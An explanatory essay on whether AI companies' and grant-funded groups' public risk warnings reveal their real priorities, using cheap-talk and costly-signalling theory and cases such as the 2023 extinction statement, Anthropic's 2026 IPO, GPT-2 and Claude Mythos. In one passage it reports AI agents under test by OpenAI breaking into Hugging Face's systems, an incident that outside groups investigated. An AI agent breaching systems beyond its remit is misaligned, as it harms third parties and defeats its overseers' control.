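# Do AI developers' and grantees' public risk statements show their real priorities?

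## What are these risk statements, and what would it mean for them to show priorities?

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and many of the non-profit groups that study it, have warned in public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. A risk statement is a public claim of this sort by an organisation or its leaders. It can take any form, from an open letter to a share prospectus, and can concern harms other than extinction, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and severe economic disruption. Commentators have argued since at least 2023 over what these statements reveal about the people who make them. Some think the alarm is sincere, while others see the statements as advertising or as an attempt to invite regulation that would hold back competitors.

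Much of that argument is about priorities. An organisation's priority is the goal it protects when two of its goals conflict. A company can believe in a danger, talk about it often and spend money on it, and still have a different priority.

### Who speaks, and who pays

The most prominent speakers are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their chief executives, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, speak for the companies and sometimes, in essays and interviews, for themselves. Employees speak too, often more bluntly. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed a 2026 petition for slower development, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum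 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some risk statements come from non-profits funded largely by grants. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems whose aims may differ from their developers', and Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress. FAR.AI, another research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

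Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Redwood's share is more than $70 million over two years.

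The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grant platform Manifund, gives rough figures for the field's donors. For 2026 it lists about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, and $100 million each from the foundations Macroscopic and Astralis. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the table's total. Funding is more concentrated than the table suggests, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest.

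Developers also fund safety work outside their own companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. So a grantee's funder may be a philanthropist with a view about AI risk or a company that sells AI.

### The forms a statement takes

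The best-known risk statement is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact.

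Experts found it awkward to voice their most serious worries, and the organisers wanted a short list of famous names to show them how many others shared those worries. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, they added that they hoped to bring the subject within the range of respectable opinion. The statement therefore had to be one that almost any worried person could sign. It contains no law, budget or deadline, and a signer who changed nothing afterwards would have broken no promise. The signatures are decent evidence that these people would hold the view in public, but very little evidence of what anyone would give up for it.

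A chief executive's essay has more room for commitments. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI and possible remedies (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, and he set out three steps towards that. He committed Anthropic to taking one step on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two depend on rival companies and governments. He also wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", which is an explicit claim about priorities.

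Testimony is a risk statement made to legislators. Amodei testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, and in his September essay he cited that testimony as an example of Anthropic's case for regulation. Witnesses have to take questions, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, though it is hard to convict anyone of lying about a forecast.

A safety framework comes closer to a promise. It is a developer's published rules for the tests and safeguards it requires before it trains or releases a stronger model. The newspaper Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its rules has two columns. One lists what Anthropic will refuse to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not commit to avoiding alone. Outsiders can therefore see which limits the company has committed to on its own.

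Companies also make risk statements because securities law requires them to. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, that sets out what could go wrong. In the S-1 it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 deal with risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The page count alone proves little, since companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

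Grant-funded groups mostly make their risk statements in research reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, over several days. The evaluation group METR published an investigation of the incident on 26 August. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation of it, and Coefficient Giving cited that work when it described its grant to Redwood. Unlike the 2023 sentence, a report of this kind describes something that has already happened, and other people can check the details.

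### Four questions that people run together

A reader can ask four separate questions about each of these statements. Is the claim true? Does the speaker believe it? Does the speaker give the risk priority over growth? Will the speaker act on the claim when doing so means losing money or a lead over rivals?

Critics of the companies are answering different questions. Daily Sabah gathered several of them in June 2026. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, disputes the content of the warnings. She holds that the real danger lies in the present, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Two others question the companies' motives. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said that the companies' talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI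 adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline competitors through regulation. Activists in the Stop AI movement call the companies' commitments empty words, a criticism someone could accept while believing that every warning is true and sincere.

The motive behind a warning does not determine whether it is true. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, compared the extinction statement to a "reverse marketing campaign", in which companies advertise the power of their products by saying that they might end the world, but he also called the danger "very real indeed". Staff at frontier developers see models that the public has not seen, which is a reason to listen to them, but even sincere staff can misjudge what they see.

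Two Anthropic researchers agreed that the danger from AI is real and that their colleagues believe in it, but they disagreed about the company's conduct. Proof that Anthropic's leaders are frightened would not settle that disagreement. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed both posts. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was "trying its best", but Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, a former employer, was acting responsibly. He said that both were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in City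 AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

A company's actions can also differ from how it ranks its priorities. Suppose that a company would sincerely choose slower progress and smaller profits if everyone else did the same. If it expects its rivals to carry on regardless, it carries on as well, because slowing down alone would lose it the lead and may leave the world no safer. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios had in mind, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. An outsider would struggle to tell this company from one interested only in growth, which would behave in the same way and could offer the same explanation.

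Safety and growth do not always conflict, which makes priorities harder to identify. Anthropic presents itself to business customers as the careful company, so its spending on safety may also help sales. Amodei also treats commercial success as a means to safety. He argues that a responsible company that leads the market pulls its competitors towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this effect is stronger for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Someone who accepts his theory can defend nearly any decision to grow as a decision for safety. To find out which the company ranks higher, one has to look for occasions when it could not have both.

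### Whose priority?

A company is a collection of people who want different things and have different powers to get them, so "Anthropic's priority" or "OpenAI's priority" is a convenient shorthand. This is unusually visible in Anthropic's share structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, describes the share classes. The founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake through its shares, elects a majority of the directors. Employees vote on certain special matters, and members of the public get ordinary voting shares. Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet each own roughly a tenth of the company in non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

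On paper, then, the founders' priorities matter most in ordinary decisions. Outside investors have to influence the company in other ways, such as through the share price and its need for more capital. But the founders are also investors. Amodei's 1.3% stake brought his estimated wealth to $19.8 billion at the offering price, so when safety and growth conflict, he may want both.

A company's statements vary with the audience as well as with who is speaking. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's official response pointed to its safeguards, its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, while Hubinger was writing in public that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prospectus is milder than either researcher. In thezvi's reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly routine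 problem and downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. These texts can differ without any of them containing a lie, because investors, reporters and fellow researchers ask about different things, and a lawyer checks some of the answers. But a reader who treats one text as the company's view will come away with a different impression depending on which text they choose.

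Grantees have their own members and audiences. A research group's staff, board and main donor may rank the dangers of AI differently, and the donor decides whether to fund the group next year.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 this debate was mostly about what developers said, because their warnings rarely conflicted with a large and visible financial decision. Then the two leading developers began to call for slower progress while they prepared to sell shares. Both announced in early June that they had filed confidential drafts with the US securities regulator. The Hugging Face incident followed. By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted this passage as a sign of growing agreement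 within the industry. Amodei's essay appeared within days, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies then took different routes. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of the work that safety and alignment required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it "unacceptable" to run something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. But in August his finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 and reminded them that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). By the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more from private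 investors (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). The delay may well have eased the pressure of investors' expectations, the reason Altman gave for it, but it did not leave OpenAI short of money.

Anthropic (2026) went ahead with the sale on 18 November, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each, nearly all of them sold by the company itself. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum in any such offering, and valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. If the warnings had only been marketing for the sale, they should have tailed off afterwards. But Amodei published another essay before the end of the month, proposing legislation to limit the speed of AI development and rejecting a pause. This is only slight evidence against the simplest version of Marcus's charge, since a listed company still has to look after its share price, and a reputation for caution helps to sell its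 products.

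## When does a statement tell us something about the speaker?

Any inference from a statement to the speaker's priorities, including the one from Amodei's November essay, depends on how much more likely a speaker with the claimed priority was to make the statement than a speaker without it. If both would have made it, the statement may still be true and important, but it isn't evidence of the speaker's priorities. In the examples below, a "sincere" company is one that has the priority it claims.

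### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, even if it proves false. Such a message can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender may want a different action and discounts the message accordingly. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will then report only a range in which the truth lies, and that, under some further assumptions, talk is more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

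A vague message can be credible where a precise one is not, as a simple example shows. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and a regulator wants its rules to be as strict as the danger is high. A developer knows the true figure but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt its smaller rivals more. If the regulator believed the developer's figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each of them, so the regulator cannot take them at face value.

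Now suppose the developer can say only "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The regulator sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "low", and above 0.3 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie even though it and the regulator want different rules. But if the developer wanted rules stricter than the regulator wants by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work, because the developer would say "high" every time and the regulator would learn nothing.

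Developers and regulators share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, so a company's warning about the danger can be informative even when the company stands to gain from giving it.

A company's claim about its own priorities is harder to believe, because a careless company wants to be seen as careful just as much as a careful one does. The careless company would therefore choose to make any statement that the careful one could make. So a reader can learn something about AI from a risk statement without learning whether the speaker puts safety first.

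Few risk statements have no consequences for the speaker. Developers address the same officials, customers and recruits year after year, and a reputation for false alarms or false assurances would hurt them. The law also penalizes some lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A share prospectus comes close to the second case on matters of fact, because false statements can lead to lawsuits, but the company has much more freedom in what it says about the future. When speakers cannot lie, readers can learn something from their silence, since they will suspect that a company that publishes no test results had bad ones.

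### What makes an act convincing

If companies' words don't show which of them are careful, their actions sometimes do. In the classic analysis, *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring which applicants are productive. The employer can use a degree to tell them apart, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get.

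In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1, in money and effort, and a more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker will not get the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive worker will if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. If y\* is 1.5, the less productive worker would have 0.5 left after the cost of education, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it. The more productive worker would have 1.25 left.

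Spence calls the difference in cost between applicants a "critical assumption". If education cost everyone the same, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was. A useful costly signal is therefore a statement or act that a speaker without the claimed priority would find too costly to imitate.

The same reasoning works for companies if what differs is the benefit. Suppose that an act such as delaying a new model costs a company c. The act convinces customers, staff and officials that the company cares about safety, and being believed is worth B to any company. A sincere company also values the added safety itself, at a further v. The insincere company will act only if B is greater than c, and the sincere one if B + v is greater than c. The act therefore separates them only when

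B < c < B + v.

Let B be $2 billion and v be $3 billion, and try three acts of different cost.

| Cost of the act ($bn) | Net gain to the insincere company | Net gain to the sincere company | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Both |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | Only the sincere company |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | Neither |

Spending $1 billion here does not show that a company cares about safety, because an indifferent company would also spend it to gain a reputation worth $2 billion. At $6 billion, even the sincere company refuses, so refusing does not show that a company is indifferent.

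Outsiders rarely know any of these quantities, but they can often tell what would raise or lower them. B is large for a company whose customers pay for caution, so such a company has to give up more for its sacrifice to be convincing. The cost of a delay depends on the market. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a frontier model makes its money in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is costly.

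The value v, the easiest to misunderstand, is how much the company thinks this particular act will do for safety, which can be far less than how much it cares about safety in general. For a company caught in the prisoner's dilemma, v may be close to zero when it considers pausing alone. B and B + v are then nearly equal, and no pause of any length can distinguish the sincere company from the other. An agreement that bound its rivals would make a pause worth more to the sincere company, and outsiders could also observe whether the company worked for or against the agreement.

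### How far to change one's mind

A company's actions rarely show for certain which kind of company it is, so an observer has to decide how much each piece of evidence should change their view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the answer once they have estimated how often each kind of company would act that way. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

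Suppose half of 1,000 companies are sincere. A sincere company issues a warning with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.6, because warnings have other uses. Then 450 sincere companies and 300 insincere ones will warn, so an observer who hears a warning should raise the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 60% (450 out of 750).

Next, some of the companies that warned do something costly. A sincere company does it with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.05. That leaves 180 sincere companies and 15 insincere ones, so the observer's estimate rises to about 92%. The act is more convincing than the warning because a sincere company is eight times as likely as an insincere one to do it, but only one and a half times as likely to warn.

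A company that warns of risks but does not take the costly step is slightly less likely to be sincere than the warning alone suggested. Of the 750 companies that warned, 270 sincere and 285 insincere ones do not take the step, so the chance that such a company is sincere is about 49%. An observer who expected most sincere companies to hold back should give little weight to a company's failure to act.

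Now suppose that a public outcry makes the same act more likely for both kinds of company, with probability 0.5 for a sincere one and 0.3 for an insincere one. Of the companies that warned, 225 sincere ones and 90 insincere ones act, so only about 71% of those that act are sincere. The act is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it was without the outcry.

In September 2026, Amodei's essay on pacing and Altman's announcement about the share sale both came four days after Coxon's resignation, which had already drawn responses from lawmakers of both parties, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Either man might have done the same without that attention, but observers should give these acts less weight as evidence of their priorities because of it.

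Repeated warnings from one company should also count for less, because a company that has warned once, for whatever reason, will probably warn again. Treating ten of its warnings as ten separate pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the estimate to more than 98%.

### Four ways to pay a price

Political scientists adopted the idea of costly signals to explain how governments convince one another that they mean their threats and promises. In October 2023 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this work to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. The report describes costly signals as statements or actions that would make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it failed to follow through. That definition best fits a public promise. With some of the mechanisms in the report, however, the sender loses something whether or not it follows through.

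In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts the same four mechanisms by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The examples in the table are from CSET.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on keeping the promise? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who backs down pays | A public commitment to test models |
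| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender who follows through can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret |

A public promise ties a developer's hands only if somebody is ready to punish the developer for breaking it. If customers and regulators wouldn't much care, the promise constrains the developer very little.

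Installment costs have a different weakness, which Quek illustrates with a foreign military base. When a government announces the base, it has spent nothing. Building it is a sunk cost, but the upkeep is paid in installments, which a later government might stop paying. A developer that announces a five-year safety budget has also spent nothing yet and might stop paying later. Unless stopping would hurt the developer, the announcement is closer to cheap talk than the size of the budget suggests.

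Quek also tested which costs people find persuasive. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each saw one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For three of the mechanisms, only a large cost made the threat more credible. With reducible costs, even a small one did, because the country got its money back if it followed through and so had a reason to do so.

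The experiment measured what persuades people about a fictional war, and people may be persuaded by the wrong things. Still, it is reasonable to look for spending that pays off only if the company keeps its word. CSET's example of interpretable models does not quite meet this standard, because even an insincere developer might invest in them, expecting to recover the money by selling a better product.

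### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

CSET used the scheme to compare two signals from rival developers. In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's safety problems and the measures the company had taken that were meant to reduce harm. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability.

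CSET judged that researchers received the system card well, but that it did less to convince anyone else of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier as a fairly inconspicuous research preview. The company had not published such detailed safety tests for ChatGPT, presumably because it ran on an older model that customers already used. ChatGPT became a sensation, and competitors hurried to respond. By CSET's account, Anthropic had shown that it would give up future revenue to avoid that kind of corner-cutting. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

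A delay is better evidence than a document, since a careless company can hire people to write a careful document. But OpenAI also spent months on safety work before it released GPT-4, so comparing its document with Anthropic's delay leaves out OpenAI's own delay. Nobody knows what Claude would have earned if Anthropic had released it first. Anthropic was also a young company with little revenue to lose, and a reputation for caution helped it recruit and raise money. In the separating condition, then, c is uncertain and B was not small. Critics also argue that holding Claude back did little to prevent a race if people at OpenAI already knew how capable it was. That would make the delay less useful, but Anthropic could still have been sincere about it.

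The paper then caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of its three authors, sat on the company's board. Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote, according to a New York Times report quoted by Futurism. Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of companies and governments. Senior people at OpenAI later discussed whether she should leave the board.

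Altman had a point that a director's criticism of their own company carries weight. Directors do not usually gain by such criticism, so outsiders tend to believe it.

On 17 November the board fired Altman, who returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. The quarrel over the paper seems to have been one part of a longer fight over who controlled the company. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that week, thought Altman was using the paper as a pretext to remove Toner, which would have given him a temporary majority and let him fill the empty seats with allies. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Toner's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single action, led to the firing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’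 OpenAI Chat With Musk*, former directors also spoke of Altman's resistance to board oversight. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that an independent review found a breakdown in trust, but that the details remain contested.

### Where the test breaks down

Altman was worried about how a regulator would read a paper written for policy analysts. Risk statements are often read by people other than their intended audience. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) studies how developers convey that their work is good for society, and points out that the same signal can mean different things to employees, competitors, customers and regulators. A delayed release may look like restraint to a regulator and like a technical problem to an investor. So the reputation gained from an act, B in the condition, is a sum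 over several audiences, some of which may think less of the company because of it.

Rosenstock also holds that declarations of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that don't. That can change, because companies learn to produce a signal once an audience starts to reward it. For example, if reporters measured concern by the number of pages on risk in a prospectus, lawyers would write more pages. Signals that require more sacrifice are harder to fake, but Rosenstock warns that they may be incompatible with staying competitive, in which case the companies that send them may not last.

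Sincere people can also be wrong. If frightened leaders wrongly conclude that the world is safest with their company in the lead, the test will not distinguish them from people who have never thought about the matter. A company can also give up a large sum for a safety measure that turns out to be useless, which is good evidence of its priorities but no evidence that its judgement is sound. Rosenstock cautions against assuming that a misleading signal was meant to mislead, since some senders had no particular message in mind. Spence had made a similar point about students, who need not think of themselves as signalling when they get a degree.

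A developer may make sacrifices for safety that never become public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk trial that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its oversight job. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's public acts would have missed these delays.

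Hidden sacrifices are unusually good evidence when they become public. A company that delays a model without telling anyone gains no reputation from the delay, so B is close to zero and even a modest sacrifice distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one. But a company may also delay quietly for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit or an embarrassing product. And the testimony became public while OpenAI was defending itself in court, when it had strong reason to want such facts known.

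Rivals also have trouble judging how careful a company is. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. "I don't know", Altman replied, adding that Anthropic probably did not know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A sincere company that cannot tell whether its competitors are being careful has less reason to think that its own care will achieve anything.

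In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, looks for ways around this. The paper calls a developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. To be confident of that, outsiders would need to know, among other things, that the company's statements about its tests and safeguards are complete as well as accurate, and that any plan to do harm would become visible in time for others to respond. The evidence is hard to share because it may reveal trade secrets, users' private data or weaknesses attackers could exploit. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could examine it and vouch for particular claims without publishing all of it. The approach is modeled on arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to find out whether each could detect the other's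 underground nuclear tests.

An audit of this kind would make statements about safety harder to fake, but it would not reveal a company's priorities directly, since a developer might behave well only because the auditors were coming. Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a laboratory had chosen an unusually well-behaved model to show its auditors. A company with something to hide would then run the risk that any employee who knew about it might report it.

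## Why would a company warn that its own product is dangerous?

A company may win customers, investors or recruits by warning about AI, which makes the warning weaker evidence of its priorities. Critics and defenders of the companies have offered five main explanations for the warnings. These imply different behavior by the companies, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Five explanations and what they predict

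The most popular explanation is that warnings make a product seem powerful. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies with record valuations need to be selling record-breaking technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who wrote about the extinction statement in Undark in 2023, thought it would also attract customers, who would fear being left behind without such a powerful tool. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson suggests that admitting a product's dangers can help sell it, since studies going back to the 1940s show that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. If advertising is the main motive, companies should exaggerate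 what their models can do, warn most when they need money, and avoid precautions that reduce their sales.

Others think the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Calo argues that reducing bias, errors and energy use takes staff and money, whereas companies can respond to a hypothetical threat with workshops and vague white papers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, adds that politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and that the companies feared the laws that might result. If this view is right, concern about present harms would fall as talk of extinction rises, and companies would say little about the harms they cause now.

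Warnings may also help with recruitment. Many capable AI researchers are worried about the technology and would rather work for a company that shares their worry. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, mentions the possibility that executives are pandering to concerned researchers and lawmakers. We would expect a company with this motive to pair its warnings with safety teams and job advertisements. It would also find it harder to keep up a pretence, because recruits see how the company behaves from the inside.

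A company might warn to protect itself from later blame. Investors who have read about a danger in a prospectus cannot easily complain that the company hid it. This motive explains the risk pages of an S-1 well, but not the essays and interviews. In a negligence lawsuit, a chief executive's statement that the product might kill people helps prove that the company foresaw the harm. A lawyer worried about blame would therefore put the warning in the prospectus, in bland words, and discourage it elsewhere.

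The remaining explanation is that the speakers believe what they say. Calo knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement and thinks most of them are genuinely concerned, although he also sees market forces at work. Believers should say the same things in private, which founders' emails can test, and they should have said them before they had anything to sell. (Some critics also charge that the warnings serve to shut out rivals through regulation, which depends on what the companies ask lawmakers to do.)

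### GPT-2

Two companies have withheld a model, saying it was dangerous, and been accused of doing so for publicity. The first was OpenAI, in February 2019, with its language model GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and released a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam.

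The GPT-2 announcement was oddly modest for an advertisement. OpenAI wrote that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects. The company admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and that it was not sure it had made the right decision. But it had briefed selected journalists in advance, according to The Next Web, which called this normal practice. Many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the day of the announcement.

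OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored public forums during this period and found no direct misuse of GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by May. The researchers attributed this discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have brought the model to the attention of some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

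According to OpenAI, outside researchers at a Middlebury Institute terrorism research centre showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But withholding the model achieved less than OpenAI might have hoped. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no language modelling experience had built a comparable model with about $50,000 of computing.

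OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a model in stages, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The announcement ended by inviting applications from people who wanted to work on language models and think through their policy implications, which is consistent with both the recruitment and advertising explanations.

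OpenAI gave up very little revenue by holding back GPT-2. The journalist Brian Merchant writes that the company had no business model before DALL-E and ChatGPT, and that its leaders instead pointed investors and partners to the goal of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. The decision is poor evidence for either side, because an indifferent company with so much attention to gain and so few sales to lose could have made the same choice as a careful one.

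In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI called its earlier caution over GPT-2 "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power (reported in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage, who had helped plan the release, objected that the release had been gradual and sensible, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. By 2025 OpenAI was defending a policy of releasing models and learning from their use, so it stood to gain from describing its old caution as excessive.

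### Claude Mythos Preview

The second case involved a much more capable model and a company with many more customers. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not make the model generally available because of this jump in ability. It shared the model with a group of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could fix their software first.

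The model was withheld from the public, but Amazon's cloud business offered some customers restricted access the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

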